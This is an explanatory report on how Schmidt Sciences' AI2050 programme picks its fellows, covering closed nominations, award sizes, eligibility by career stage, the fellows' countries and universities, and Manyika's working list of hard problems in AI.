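# How Schmidt Sciences chooses its AI2050 fellows: nominations, eligibility and criteria

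## What is AI2050, and what does a fellowship provide?

AI2050 is a fellowship programme for researchers working on problems that its founders think people must solve for society to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI). Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds the programme. AI2050 began in February 2022 and has named 127 fellows in five yearly cohorts. Thirty are Senior Fellows, established leaders who have made significant contributions to a field. The other 97 are Early Career Fellows, a category aimed at postdoctoral researchers and pre-tenure academics, whose posts are not yet permanent.

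The year in the name comes from what Schmidt Sciences calls its motivating question, which every fellow's project has to address: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" The full question also covers which problems people solved and which opportunities they took to get there. To answer it, a researcher starts from a good outcome, identifies what had to go right, and works on some part of that now. Schmidt Sciences' own first answer is a working list of hard problems, and each award funds work on one or more of them.

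How Schmidt Sciences selects fellows matters because it gives the money to specific people it has chosen. Candidates cannot apply and can enter the programme only through closed nomination.

### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

The programme began at Schmidt Futures, an older philanthropic venture of the same couple. The Schmidts pledged $125 million to the programme over five years. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived it and have co-chaired it from the start. Manyika had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. He is also a senior vice president at Google.

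The idea for AI2050 drew on two publications. Eric Schmidt had written *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher. Manyika was editing an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on AI and society. At the launch, Eric and Wendy Schmidt both spoke of dangers as well as benefits. He compared AI with the early internet and social media, when nobody expected the new platforms to disrupt elections, and she hoped to invest in people "both optimistic and cautious about AI". In the months before the launch, the couple had also set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on American competitiveness, and a programme at Yale University on AI and national power.

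Schmidt Futures named the first five Senior Fellows in the launch announcement. They were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Percy Liang, both of Stanford; Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford. Schmidt Futures (2022) announced the first fifteen Early Career Fellows, at ten universities and one national laboratory, on 8 November 2022.

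AI2050 moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences halfway through its second cohort. Schmidt Futures announced the seven Senior Fellows of 2023, but Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the nineteen Early Career Fellows of the same cohort on 4 March 2024. The new body described itself as a charitable organisation that had evolved from the core science work of Schmidt Futures, with Stuart Feldman as president and chief scientist.

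The move seems to have changed little for AI2050. The co-chairs stayed, as did the motivating question, the $125 million pledge and the executive director, Mark Greaves. Apart from Greaves, the programme's team page lists an associate, a manager of delivery and grantee affairs, and an adviser, a small staff for a programme of this size. A cohort's year is the label AI2050 gives it and may not match the year its fellows were announced. AI2050 split the announcement of its "2023" cohort and made more than half of the fellows public in 2024.

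### The two fellowships

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the programme's public list of fellows, the Senior Fellowship supports leaders whose projects are often ambitious, interdisciplinary and hard to fund through traditional sources. The Early Career Fellowship has similar aims, and Schmidt Sciences calls it an "enabling fellowship" that encourages bold work on hard problems in AI. Both fellowships pay for a specific project, so they are closer to research grants than to prizes, although Senior Fellows qualify through their past work.

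The fellows' projects vary a good deal. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, a 2024 Senior Fellow, is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability that a model will do something rare and harmful that never showed up in testing. The 2023 group's work included drug discovery in Africa, household robots and art installations that engage communities with AI. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) reports that the MIT economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in the 2026 cohort, is studying how to turn patterns that AI can detect into testable theories. Andrea Bajcsy, an Early Career Fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, is developing methods to steer general-purpose robots so that they can predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help.

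AI2050 generally reserves five senior and fifteen early career awards a year, but may exceed both numbers when it considers the pool of candidates "extraordinary". The table shows the actual size of each cohort, the sums the programme announced and the length of the awards.

| Cohort | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Total | Announced funding | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Up to $4 million (early career only) | Two years |
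| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 | Up to $7 million (senior), up to $5.5 million (early career) | Two years |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 | Up to $12 million | Two years |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 | $18 million | Three years |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 | Up to $16 million | Three years |
| All | 30 | 97 | 127 | | |

Five is a fair guide to the number of senior awards, since the programme has made more than five in three years out of five, but never more than seven. The early career group has grown every year since the first cohort, the only one as small as fifteen. In March 2024 Schmidt Sciences gave the usual range as 15 to 20, but the 2025 and 2026 cohorts were larger. It is simpler to read fifteen as a minimum, though every pool since 2022 may have been extraordinary.

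### How much money, and for how long

The announced totals are all for groups of fellows, and nearly all are upper limits. The clearest figures for individuals are the oldest. In 2022 Schmidt Futures told its first Early Career Fellows that each could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and Schmidt Sciences repeated that limit for the 2023 cohort. The announced budgets were too small for every fellow to receive the full amount. Fifteen awards of $300,000 would total $4.5 million, but the 2022 cohort's budget was $4 million. Nineteen would total $5.7 million, but the 2023 cohort's budget was $5.5 million. The seven Senior Fellows of 2023 shared up to $7 million, an average of up to $1 million each, which is more than three times the early career limit. The launch announcement gave no separate sum for the first five Senior Fellows.

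Since the third cohort, the programme has announced a single sum for both groups. Schmidt Sciences (2024) put it at up to $12 million for that year's 25 fellows and gave no limit per person. The $300,000 ceiling for Early Career Fellows had probably been dropped by then, because if the five Senior Fellows again averaged $1 million, the remaining $7 million would allow $350,000 for each of the twenty Early Career Fellows. Schmidt Sciences' current descriptions of the two fellowships give no ceiling, so the old figure is not a reliable guide to the present limit.

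For 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced that 28 scholars were eligible for "more than $18 million". The 2026 cohort is the same size but is eligible for up to $16 million over three years, according to Kohlhaas (2026), *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, a Carnegie Mellon news item, and the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, confirms that the 2026 cohort has six senior and 22 early career fellows. That is one fewer senior award than in 2025, which explains part of the $2 million drop but probably not all of it.

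The fellowships were extended from two years to three with the 2025 cohort. Schmidt Sciences had described the 2024 fellowships as two-year awards. A year later The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, reported from the programme's press release that the new fellows would receive their funding over three years, and the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship* also gives a three-year term. On the programme's website, Schmidt Sciences still described both fellowships as two-year awards in November 2025, but had changed this to three years by July 2026. Neither version of the website gives a reason for the change.

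It is harder to tell whether the third year brought more money per year, because individual awards are mostly not public. One exception is the Senior Fellowship awarded to David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia. It provides $1 million over three years, according to the university's School of Data Science in *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If all six Senior Fellows of 2026 can receive the same amount, up to $10 million is left for the 22 Early Career Fellows. That is about $455,000 each, or roughly $152,000 a year, compared with $150,000 a year under the old ceiling of $300,000 over two years. On this estimate, early career awards have grown longer at about the same yearly rate, while a Senior Fellow's $1 million now has to cover one more year than it did for the 2023 group. The estimate relies on a single senior award and would change if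 other senior awards were larger or smaller.

The announced sums add up to about $62.5 million, half of what the Schmidts pledged in 2022 for a period that ends early in 2027. Actual spending could be well above this total, which excludes the first five Senior Fellows and whatever the programme spends on events, staff and extra support for fellows. It could also be lower, since most of the sums are maximums.

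### What comes besides the grant

Some of that extra support is also financial, including additional funding for joint projects. The 2025 and 2026 cohorts could also get help with computing, which The American Bazaar describes as funding for exceptional needs, where a lack of access to hardware would otherwise hold a project back. This could matter a great deal to academics who train or run large models. Schmidt Futures also told the 2023 Senior Fellows that they might be eligible for more support as their research developed. Fellows may therefore receive more than their first award, but none of the announcements gives an amount for the additional support.

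The fellowship's other benefits are contacts. Fellows meet once a year to present their findings, hear from experts and meet people in other disciplines. Early Career Fellows also get what Schmidt Sciences calls "connections to stakeholders", people who can help them advance their research and bring its results to a wider audience. Earlier announcements promised access to the Schmidt organisations' network of experts. It is hard to judge from outside how useful these contacts are, but an introduction to someone like Russell or Rus may help a new assistant professor a fair amount.

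In return, Schmidt Sciences expects openness, stating that AI2050-supported work "is open-source and published" so that society can benefit from it. This is stronger than the announcements of the first two early career cohorts, which promised only that the fellows' results would become public "in the coming years". But the current wording specifies no licence, deadline or exceptions, and leaves unclear whether fellows must release code and data along with their papers.

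## How are fellows nominated and chosen, and how much of this is public?

Both AI2050 fellowships use closed nominations, "so there is no application". Only people or organisations that Schmidt Sciences has asked can nominate candidates. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* also rule out unsolicited proposals across the whole organisation.

AI2050 has no way of accepting applications, but people searching for grants online may get a different impression. Granted AI's *AI2050 fellowships*, an entry in a grant directory, lists "rolling deadlines" and gives advice on preparing a submission. Most of the advice looks like generic text for any grant, and the entry carries a warning that it may be out of date, but a researcher who relied on it could still spend weeks on an application.

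### From nomination to award

The fullest public account of what happens after a nomination is a job advertisement, Schmidt Sciences' *Associate, AI2050*. The Associate runs the fellowships from day to day, including selection and review for both kinds of fellow, and reports to the director of the AI and Advanced Computing Institute, the part of Schmidt Sciences that houses AI2050. The two of them assess candidates and proposals internally, conduct due diligence and coordinate expert review. After an award is approved, the Associate works on the grant with the manager of delivery and grantee affairs, then keeps in touch with the fellows, tracks their progress and helps work out whether they need more support.

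The posting lists duties but gives no timetable, so the real order may differ. For example, staff might send proposals to experts before they look into candidates' backgrounds. The posting also doesn't define "diligence", which in grant-making usually means checking the recipient and the host institution before committing money.

The mention of proposals suggests that "no application" means only that candidates cannot start the process themselves. Nominees probably still write a proposal, since staff and experts need a description of the project to assess. The proposal's length is not public, nor is whether every nominee writes one or only those on a shortlist.

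The posting also mentions a "review committee", whose stated purpose is to evaluate new opportunities for the programme's future direction. Some of its members may also review candidates, but nothing in the posting connects the committee with individual awards.

The advertisement is undated, but it says Schmidt Sciences was founded in 2024, so it must have been written in or after that year. Schmidt Futures ran the process that chose the first fellows, so it is safer to treat these steps as recent practice than as the process for all five cohorts.

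Ryan Gajarawala is now the Associate. According to his official biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala*, he runs AI2050 and leads its strategy, execution and selection. He has a Harvard degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and has worked on cloud computing at Microsoft and on AI tools for climate projects. The Associate probably manages the selection process, and somebody more senior approves the result. The job posting required two to four years of work experience and expertise in at least one of the programme's hard problems, which would be limited qualifications for making the final decision on large grants to senior professors in many disciplines.

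The Associate assesses candidates with the institute director, but it is not clear who that is. Nobody on the Schmidt Sciences team page has that title. Besides Gajarawala, Greaves and the co-chairs, the page lists Megan Wilmot as manager of delivery and grantee affairs and Mike Belinsky as adviser.

AI tools may also play a part in the process. Under a policy of 2 September, Schmidt Sciences (2026) and its reviewers will not upload confidential proposals to public AI tools that might retain or disclose the contents. But the organisation, which reviews thousands of proposals a year, may use privacy-preserving AI tools to help administer, analyse and evaluate them. The policy applies to Schmidt Sciences in general and does not mention AI2050. A programme that considers only invited candidates also has less need for such tools than one with an open call, so the policy is weak evidence about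 how AI2050 works.

### What AI2050 does not publish

AI2050 does not publish who may nominate fellows. Nominators could be heads of department, university research offices, Schmidt Sciences staff, the co-chairs or some mixture of these. AI2050 does not say whether existing fellows have a role, though they would be an obvious group to ask because there are more than a hundred of them and they know the programme. It also gives no guidance on whether nominators can propose colleagues at their own university, or whether researchers can ask for a nomination.

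The number of nominees is also private, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. With 28 awards in 2026, a nominee's chance would have been nearly even if there were 60 nominees, but about one in twenty if there were 600. Knowing the rate would help a young academic decide how much effort to put into a proposal.

Schmidt Sciences does not identify the expert reviewers or the people who make the final decision, and it has not explained the co-chairs' role, which could range from setting the programme's general direction to approving every fellow. The announcements of new cohorts give little more detail. Schmidt Futures introduced the first Early Career Fellows in 2022 without describing how it had found them. In March 2024 Schmidt Sciences wrote that it selects early career researchers "through a rigorous process" but did not describe that process. News from the fellows' universities also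 gives little information about nominations. Kohlhaas, for instance, describes the work of three new fellows at Carnegie Mellon without identifying who nominated them.

There is no public calendar either. News of early career fellows has come out at various times between October and March, so outsiders cannot infer from it which month nominations open.

### Other ways the same philanthropy chooses researchers

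Nominations can be closed without being this secretive. Schmidt Sciences runs another invitation-only programme, Schmidt Science Polymaths, for recently tenured professors, and tells its nominators much more. A university research office has put Schmidt Sciences' four-page *Schmidt Science Polymaths Guidance for Nominating Partners* (2025) online. Polymaths receive $500,000 a year for up to five years, or as much as $2.5 million, which is considerably more than Danks's AI2050 award.

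For the Polymath programme, Schmidt Sciences takes nominations from a select group of institutions and from individual leaders in science. Staff review the nominations and invite promising candidates to apply. The programme's guide covers the eligibility rules, selection criteria, application contents and dates of three webinars about the process. According to the guide, fewer than 10% of applicants receive an award. It does not name the reviewers or the invited institutions, but it gives nominators and candidates a rough idea of what to expect.

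Schmidt Science Fellows, which Schmidt Sciences runs with the Rhodes Trust, publishes more about its selection process. It pays for scientists to move into a new discipline after their PhD, and partner institutions nominate the candidates. Its *2027 Guidance for Nominating Partners* describes each stage. Partners confirm that they want to take part, then submit names, up to a quota. Their nominees complete a full application. Leading researchers from the broad discipline of each candidate's PhD assess the applications between August and October, and senior figures from science, business and society interview the finalists in January. The programme's board makes the final decision in March.

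Students cannot apply directly, but they can usually find out how to seek a nomination. Schmidt Science Fellows asks each partner to open the opportunity to all of its graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. At Cambridge, students can nominate themselves to a university panel by sending a letter of interest, according to the University of Cambridge's *FAQs*. The programme now plans to publish the names of partners that agree to it, partly so that students can check whether they are eligible. When Schmidt Science Fellows announced its 32 fellows for 2026, it said that 25 institutions had nominated them and named the nominating institution beside each fellow whose work it described.

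| | AI2050 | Schmidt Science Polymaths | Schmidt Science Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Not public | Selected institutions and individual leaders | Partner institutions, up to a quota |
| What candidates submit | Probably a proposal | CV, past accomplishments, top five publications, possible projects, eight or more references | Full application, including a letter from the PhD supervisor |
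| Timetable | Not public | Nominations from June to August, decisions in April | Nominations by mid-May, decisions in March |
| Who makes the final decision | Not public | Not in the guidance | The programme's board |
| Success rate | Not public | Under 10% of applicants | Not in the guidance |

Schmidt Sciences also uses open calls for AI research. In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) invited AI safety researchers to apply for up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months on the safety of models that do much of their computing while they work on an answer, rather than during training. Applicants had about six weeks to submit an initial expression of interest of up to 500 words. Earlier that year, the organisation had called for early-career researchers to study the effects of AI on jobs, offering a preliminary award of $10,000 to develop a proposal and up to $200,000 for experiments.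 Schmidt Sciences can therefore run open competitions in AI, including for people at the same career stage as many AI2050 fellows, but it has not explained why it chose a different method for AI2050.

### The case for closed nomination

One likely reason is the amount of work a competitive grant programme creates, most of it for people who get nothing. If fewer than one in ten Polymath applicants succeed, more than nine people prepare an unsuccessful application for every award, and each has to list at least eight referees. Those applicants have already passed a round of nominations, so an open competition for AI2050 would probably draw many more candidates per award, and its few staff would have to deal with them. Schmidt Sciences now accepts no more than two new proposals a year from the same lead researcher under any one open call, to address "concerns about inundation".

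But an open programme can also limit the work for applicants and reviewers by starting with a short round. A 500-word expression of interest takes a researcher perhaps a day to write and a reviewer a few minutes to read, and only the people who pass that stage need to write anything longer. Saving work is therefore about as good a reason for a short first round as for a closed one.

A better argument is that nominators can find people who would never apply. AI2050 wants work across disciplines, and some of the people who do it may not think of themselves as AI researchers. Stephanie Dinkins, a 2023 Senior Fellow, is a professor of art at Stony Brook University and might not see a call for AI proposals. A well-informed nominator can also vouch for someone whose written plans look odd. This matters because AI2050 aims to fund projects with few other sources of support. It also fits Schmidt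 Sciences' general description of its grant-making as a search for researchers with early-stage, high-risk ideas.

How well this works depends on whom the programme asks for nominations. Nominators can only suggest people they have heard of, so well-connected professors may suggest candidates whom other funders already know. For the Polymath programme, Schmidt Sciences encourages nominations of people outside the United States and people from groups underrepresented in research. It may give AI2050's nominators similar instructions, but none are public.

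### Networks and fairness

The main objection to closed nomination is that it makes a researcher's chances depend on who knows them. An excellent scientist at a university with no links to the programme may never be nominated, and would have no way of finding out. Well-connected researchers would still have an advantage under an open call, but anyone could apply.

Studies of other funders give some reason for concern. *Gender differences in research performance and its impact on careers* summarises a well-known 1997 paper by Wennerås and Wold on biomedical grant applications. They found that having friends on the relevant committee considerably improved an applicant's chances, and that women needed a performance 160% higher than men's to succeed. About ten years later, Sandström and Hällsten repeated the study at the same research council. They found that the bias against women had gone,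 with women having a slightly better chance than men, but that personal ties still helped.

These results concern competitions in which researchers submitted their own applications, and neither paper studied AI2050. They show that connections can distort expert review even when entry is open, so an open call would not by itself make AI2050 fair. Closed nomination adds an earlier point at which connections can matter, because a researcher without a nominator cannot compete at all. But a nominator who knows a candidate well may know things about their ability that a stranger reading a CV would miss. Nomination systems cannot avoid personal ties, and it is difficult to tell informed judgement from favouritism.

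Outsiders cannot tell whether an imbalance among AI2050 fellows arose in the nominations or in the review, because they see only the winners. Suppose that a quarter of the fellows in some year were women. If women were also a quarter of the nominees, the imbalance arose before the review began, and the remedy would be to ask different nominators or give them different instructions. If women were half of the nominees, the imbalance arose during the review. The same problem makes it hard to explain why some universities and countries have so many fellows.

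Wennerås and Wold's findings depended on comparing successful with unsuccessful applicants. AI2050 has good reasons not to publish the names of people it turned down, who might be embarrassed and in some cases may not know they were nominated. Reviewers may also be franker in private. These reasons justify protecting individuals, but they do not explain why the programme withholds the rules reviewers follow, or totals such as the number of nominees by career stage, gender and country. The Polymath guide gives a success rate without identifying any unsuccessful candidate.

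### Conflicts of interest

A selection process that relies on personal knowledge needs clear rules about when reviewers should step aside, such as when a candidate is a former student, co-author or business partner. AI2050 may well have internal rules for this, but it has not published any.

Manyika's position raises the question most visibly because he also holds a senior post at Google, one of the largest developers of AI. Schmidt Sciences is open about the connection and gave both of his titles when it announced the 2024 fellows. It has not disclosed whether he sees the nominations or approves the awards. If he does, it would be useful to know what happens when a candidate has worked for Google or proposes to test Google's models against those of its competitors. There is no evidence that Google has influenced the choice of any fellow. Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions* gave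 the role of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in that organisation as "None", but that answer does not cover what one of their executives does as co-chair of AI2050.

Such rules would apply to others besides Manyika. Several fellows have founded AI companies, including Daniela Rus (Liquid AI) and Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), and anyone who nominates or reviews a candidate like that could have a financial interest in the candidate's company.

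## Who is eligible, by career stage and country?

Schmidt Sciences publishes only a short phrase on eligibility for each type of fellow. Early Career Fellows are "postdoctoral and pre-tenure researchers from around the world", and Senior Fellows are "established leaders who have made significant contributions to their field". When it announced the 2024 cohort, it worded the early career rule slightly more strictly, saying that these fellows "occupy" postdoctoral or pre-tenure research positions. On AI2050's home page, it adds only that the awards support researchers "from across the globe and at various stages in their careers".

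None of these pages gives an age limit, a maximum number of years since the PhD or a list of eligible countries. Early announcements called the fellows "young researchers" but did not define "young". The pages don't explicitly require a doctorate either, although the announcements for 2022 and 2023 put "Ph.D" after every Early Career Fellow's name.

Some grant directories give more precise rules. Granted AI's *AI2050 Fellowship* limits eligibility to researchers "within 10 years of PhD" and adds a category for independent researchers with strong track records. Granted AI presents its details as taken from the official page, but AI2050's own pages contain neither rule, and AI2050 has never listed a fellow without an institution or company. The ten-year limit could mislead someone who finished a PhD twelve years ago, spent several years in industry and has only just become an assistant professor,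 because no official rule excludes that person.

### How strictly AI2050 applies the early career rule

Most Early Career Fellows fit the rule easily. Of the 75 chosen from 2022 to 2025, 62 were assistant professors or about to become one. Zongyi Li, for example, was a postdoc at MIT when MIT News reported his 2025 award, but AI2050 listed him as an incoming assistant professor at New York University. Postdocs are evidently eligible, but only six of the 75 were postdocs or research fellows with no professorship announced. Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists three of the six: Elizaveta Semenova at Oxford, Gissella Bejarano at Baylor and Huan Zhang at Carnegie Mellon.

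Job titles are a poor guide to which fellowship a person could receive. Marzyeh Ghassemi (2024) and Tess Smidt (2025) were both associate professors at MIT when they became Early Career Fellows. That rank comes with tenure at many American universities, but MIT usually promotes people to it a few years before deciding on tenure, so both could have been pre-tenure. The announcements do not give their tenure status. Roger Grosse was also an associate professor when he joined the 2024 cohort, but as a Senior Fellow. At Toronto, where he works, the rank normally comes with tenure.

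The rule is harder to apply outside North America, because many countries have no close equivalent of tenure. Linda Eggert joined the 2023 cohort as an incoming associate professor at Oxford, where that is the usual title for a first permanent academic post, so a strict reading of the rule might have excluded her. Antonio Orvieto, a 2024 fellow, led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and two of the 2026 fellows have similar jobs there. AI2050 seems to look for people at about the stage of a new American assistant professor, whether or not their posts are permanent. Jennifer Ngadiuba probably fits this description too, since she was an associate scientist at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, a post broadly comparable to a tenure-track one.

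Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave fit the "pre-tenure" description less well. Hendrycks was executive director of the Center for AI Safety when he became a fellow in the 2023 cohort, and Gleave was co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI when he joined the 2025 cohort. Both organisations are AI safety nonprofits, and neither leader is a postdoc or waiting for a tenure decision. They count as "pre-tenure" only if the term covers anyone who has never had tenure, including most engineers in industry.

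AI2050 most likely cares about how experienced a researcher is and uses academic terms because nearly all of its candidates are academics. Gleave's case is the better evidence for this, because Schmidt Sciences chose him after describing early career fellows as people who "occupy" postdoctoral or pre-tenure positions, so it evidently does not treat that description as binding. Still, the 75 fellows include two nonprofit leaders and nobody listed at a company, which does not suggest that AI2050 often looks outside universities.

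### Who counts as an established leader

The senior rule is looser because it names no type of job. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, like Grosse, was an associate professor when he became a Senior Fellow in 2025. The rule refers to leaders in "their field", so Senior Fellows don't have to be computer scientists. The 2023 group included the artist Stephanie Dinkins and Kelly Chibale, who works on drug discovery at the University of Cape Town. Senior Fellows don't need a university post either. Tobias Rees, a 2023 fellow, is chief executive of a company called Limn, and Francis Bach, a 2026 fellow, is a research director at Inria, France's national institute for digital science. But Rees is the only one of the first 24 Senior Fellows whom AI2050 lists without an academic affiliation.

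A recently tenured professor may be too senior for the Early Career fellowship and not yet distinguished enough for the Senior one. Schmidt Sciences has the Polymath programme for this group, but it is not specifically about AI. None of the 99 fellows named from 2022 to 2025 has held both AI2050 fellowships, and it is not clear whether an Early Career Fellow could later become a Senior Fellow.

### Where the fellows work

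Counting fellows by country is difficult because AI2050 updates their affiliations. Raphaël Millière was at Macquarie University in Australia when he received his award in 2024, but he is now listed at Oxford, so a count from the current list would omit Australia. Eggert's listed affiliation has changed from Oxford to Stanford. Gillian Hadfield, a 2023 Senior Fellow, was at the University of Toronto that year and is now listed at Johns Hopkins.

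The table below uses affiliations at the time of the award as far as possible, or the new post if a fellow was about to start one. Schmidt Sciences appears to count the same way. When it announced the 2023 early career fellows, it gave totals of four countries and seventeen institutions, which match the list with incoming posts included.

| Cohort | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Other countries | US share |
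|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 1 | None | 80% |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 2 | India 1, South Africa 1 | 73% |
| 2024 | 17 | 1 | 3 | Australia 1, Germany 1, India 1, Singapore 1 | 68% |
| 2025 | 17 | 3 | 3 | Switzerland 3, India 1, Singapore 1 | 61% |
| 2022–2025 | 69 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 70% |

The 2023 row assumes that Limn counts as American. The total of nine countries is one more than the official figure. Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025) lists 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries after the 2025 awards. The country totals would match if AI2050 had already counted Millière at Oxford.

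The fellowship is open to people in any country, but seven in ten fellows worked in the United States, and nearly nine in ten worked there, in Britain or in Canada. The US share has fallen with each cohort, and was 76% in the first two cohorts combined and 64% in the next two. This may reflect a deliberate effort to look beyond the United States, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

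The 2025 cohort shows how much a single institution can affect these figures. Switzerland had its first fellows that year, three assistant professors at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). Without them, the American share would have been the same as in 2024.

Announcements by universities and other bodies identify the institutions of 19 of the 28 fellows for 2026. Twelve of the 19 fellows work in the United States. Moore and Halpern report five at MIT, Kohlhaas reports three at Carnegie Mellon, and a notice carried by Targeted News Service lists two at Cornell Tech. The other two are David Danks, announced by the UVA School of Data Science, and Juan Carlos Perdomo, an assistant professor at New York University according to Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo*. One fellow is at the University of Toronto. The remaining six belong to the ELLIS network and work in four European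 countries, with three in Germany and one in France.

The final American share for 2026 is therefore between 43% and 75%, depending on where the other nine fellows work, so it is too early to say whether the decline has continued. Bach and the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf appear to be the first Senior Fellows based in continental Europe. Every earlier Senior Fellow outside the United States worked in Britain or Canada, except Chibale in South Africa.

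The table counts fellows by where they work, not by nationality. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships* highlighted Ganguli, Surbhi Goel and Krishna Pillutla in the 2025 cohort. Only Pillutla, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, worked in India. Ganguli and Goel were at American universities, so they count towards the American total. AI2050 doesn't publish fellows' origins or citizenship, which can differ. The fellows are probably a more international group by birth than the table suggests, but most of the money goes to projects at American institutions.

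### Concentration in a few universities

Six universities had 44 of the first 99 fellows, counted the same way as the countries.

| University | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Stanford | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Toronto | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Oxford | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| UC Berkeley | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

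MIT had a fifth of the 2024 cohort. It has five fellows in the 2026 cohort, one senior and four early career, which brings its total to 17 of the programme's 127 fellows, or about 13%. Its share varies a good deal from year to year, but this need not mean that the programme's view of MIT has changed. A university that averages between three and four fellows a year will quite often get two or five by chance.

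Fellows in some countries are more concentrated at a few institutions than fellows in the programme as a whole. All nine Canadian fellows up to 2025 worked at Toronto or at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and six of the ten British fellows were at Oxford. The three Indian fellows each came from a different institution, in Bangalore, Bombay and Madras.

New fellows also tend to come from institutions that already have a fellow from an earlier cohort, as 19 of the 28 did in 2025. We would expect this if nominations came through existing contacts, but also if AI2050 simply picked the best people each year, because departments that hire well tend to keep doing so.

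### Why the same places keep appearing

As with any other imbalance among the fellows, outsiders cannot tell whether this pattern arose in the nominations or in the review. A simpler explanation may be that these universities employ a large share of the people who do this kind of work.

MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Toronto have some of the largest and strongest groups in AI, which must account for some of the concentration of fellows there. Even a perfectly fair process would choose many of their researchers. To tell whether MIT's 13% is too high, we would need to know what share of all suitable candidates work at MIT, and nobody has published that figure. It would also be hard to produce, because the programme covers philosophy, economics and art as well as computer science, and because deciding who is "suitable" requires the same judgement we are trying to check.

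But where AI research is done can't fully explain where the fellows work. Chinese universities produce a large part of the world's AI research, so China should have had several fellows if awards simply followed the amount of research, yet none of the first 99 worked in mainland China. None worked in Japan, South Korea or Latin America either, and only one worked in Africa.

AI2050 has no published rule against candidates from any of these places. It may receive few nominations from them, or reviewers may find it harder to judge researchers they have never met. Political tension between China and the United States could also discourage the funder and Chinese candidates, particularly as Eric Schmidt has been active in debates about American competitiveness.

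AI2050 funds people well away from the main American centres, as Pillutla, Chibale and the EPFL group show. But a candidate in a country with no previous fellows has no local example to point to and no obvious person to ask for a nomination.

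## How do the hard problems and other criteria shape the choice?

An eligible candidate also needs a suitable project. Schmidt Sciences makes awards for "exceptional work" on one or more items from the working list of hard problems. It says it wants to encourage research that is bold, ambitious and socially beneficial, often multidisciplinary and typically hard to fund. It has not published any weights or scoring scheme, so outsiders don't know how reviewers would compare a brilliant but conventional project with a riskier one that no other funder would support.

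The words "often" and "typically" leave AI2050 a lot of freedom. A project in a single discipline can win, and so can one that another funder might have supported. Only the quality of the work and its connection to the list of hard problems look like firm requirements.

### The working list

Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sorts ten problems into four groups. It draws on research and initiatives that he and Eric Schmidt had taken part in, and on conversations with people who develop AI or study its effects on society.

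| Group | Problem | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1 | Overcoming the scientific and technical limits on more powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| | 2 | Fixing faults that cause harm or erode trust, such as bias, false statements and poor security |
| | 3 | Keeping increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with human values |
| Impact | 4 | Using AI on humanity's greatest challenges, for example in health, climate and basic science |
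| | 5 | Handling AI's effects on work, competition and economic inclusion |
| | 6 | Giving people and countries outside AI development access to it and a part in shaping it |
| Responsibility | 7 | Researching, releasing and using AI responsibly in different settings and cultures |
| | 8 | Managing misuse, rivalry and cooperation among countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | 9 | Adapting government, education and other institutions to AI |
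| | 10 | Working out what it means to be human in the age of AI |

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For the tenth problem, Manyika quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wondered how people would use their time once they no longer had to worry about money.

A hard problem counts as "solved" if researchers make dramatic advances on it, or enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties as AI and its uses change. They could therefore "solve" the control of powerful AI without finding a permanent answer, provided their methods kept improving faster than the risks grew.

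Schmidt Futures published the first version of the hard problems list at the launch in 2022, to guide the programme's investments, and promised to update it often. At the end of August 2026, the version on AI2050's website was still from June 2023. It includes a promise of further revisions, but no newer version seems to be public. Unless staff work from an unpublished update, the 2026 fellows had to fit a list about three years old.

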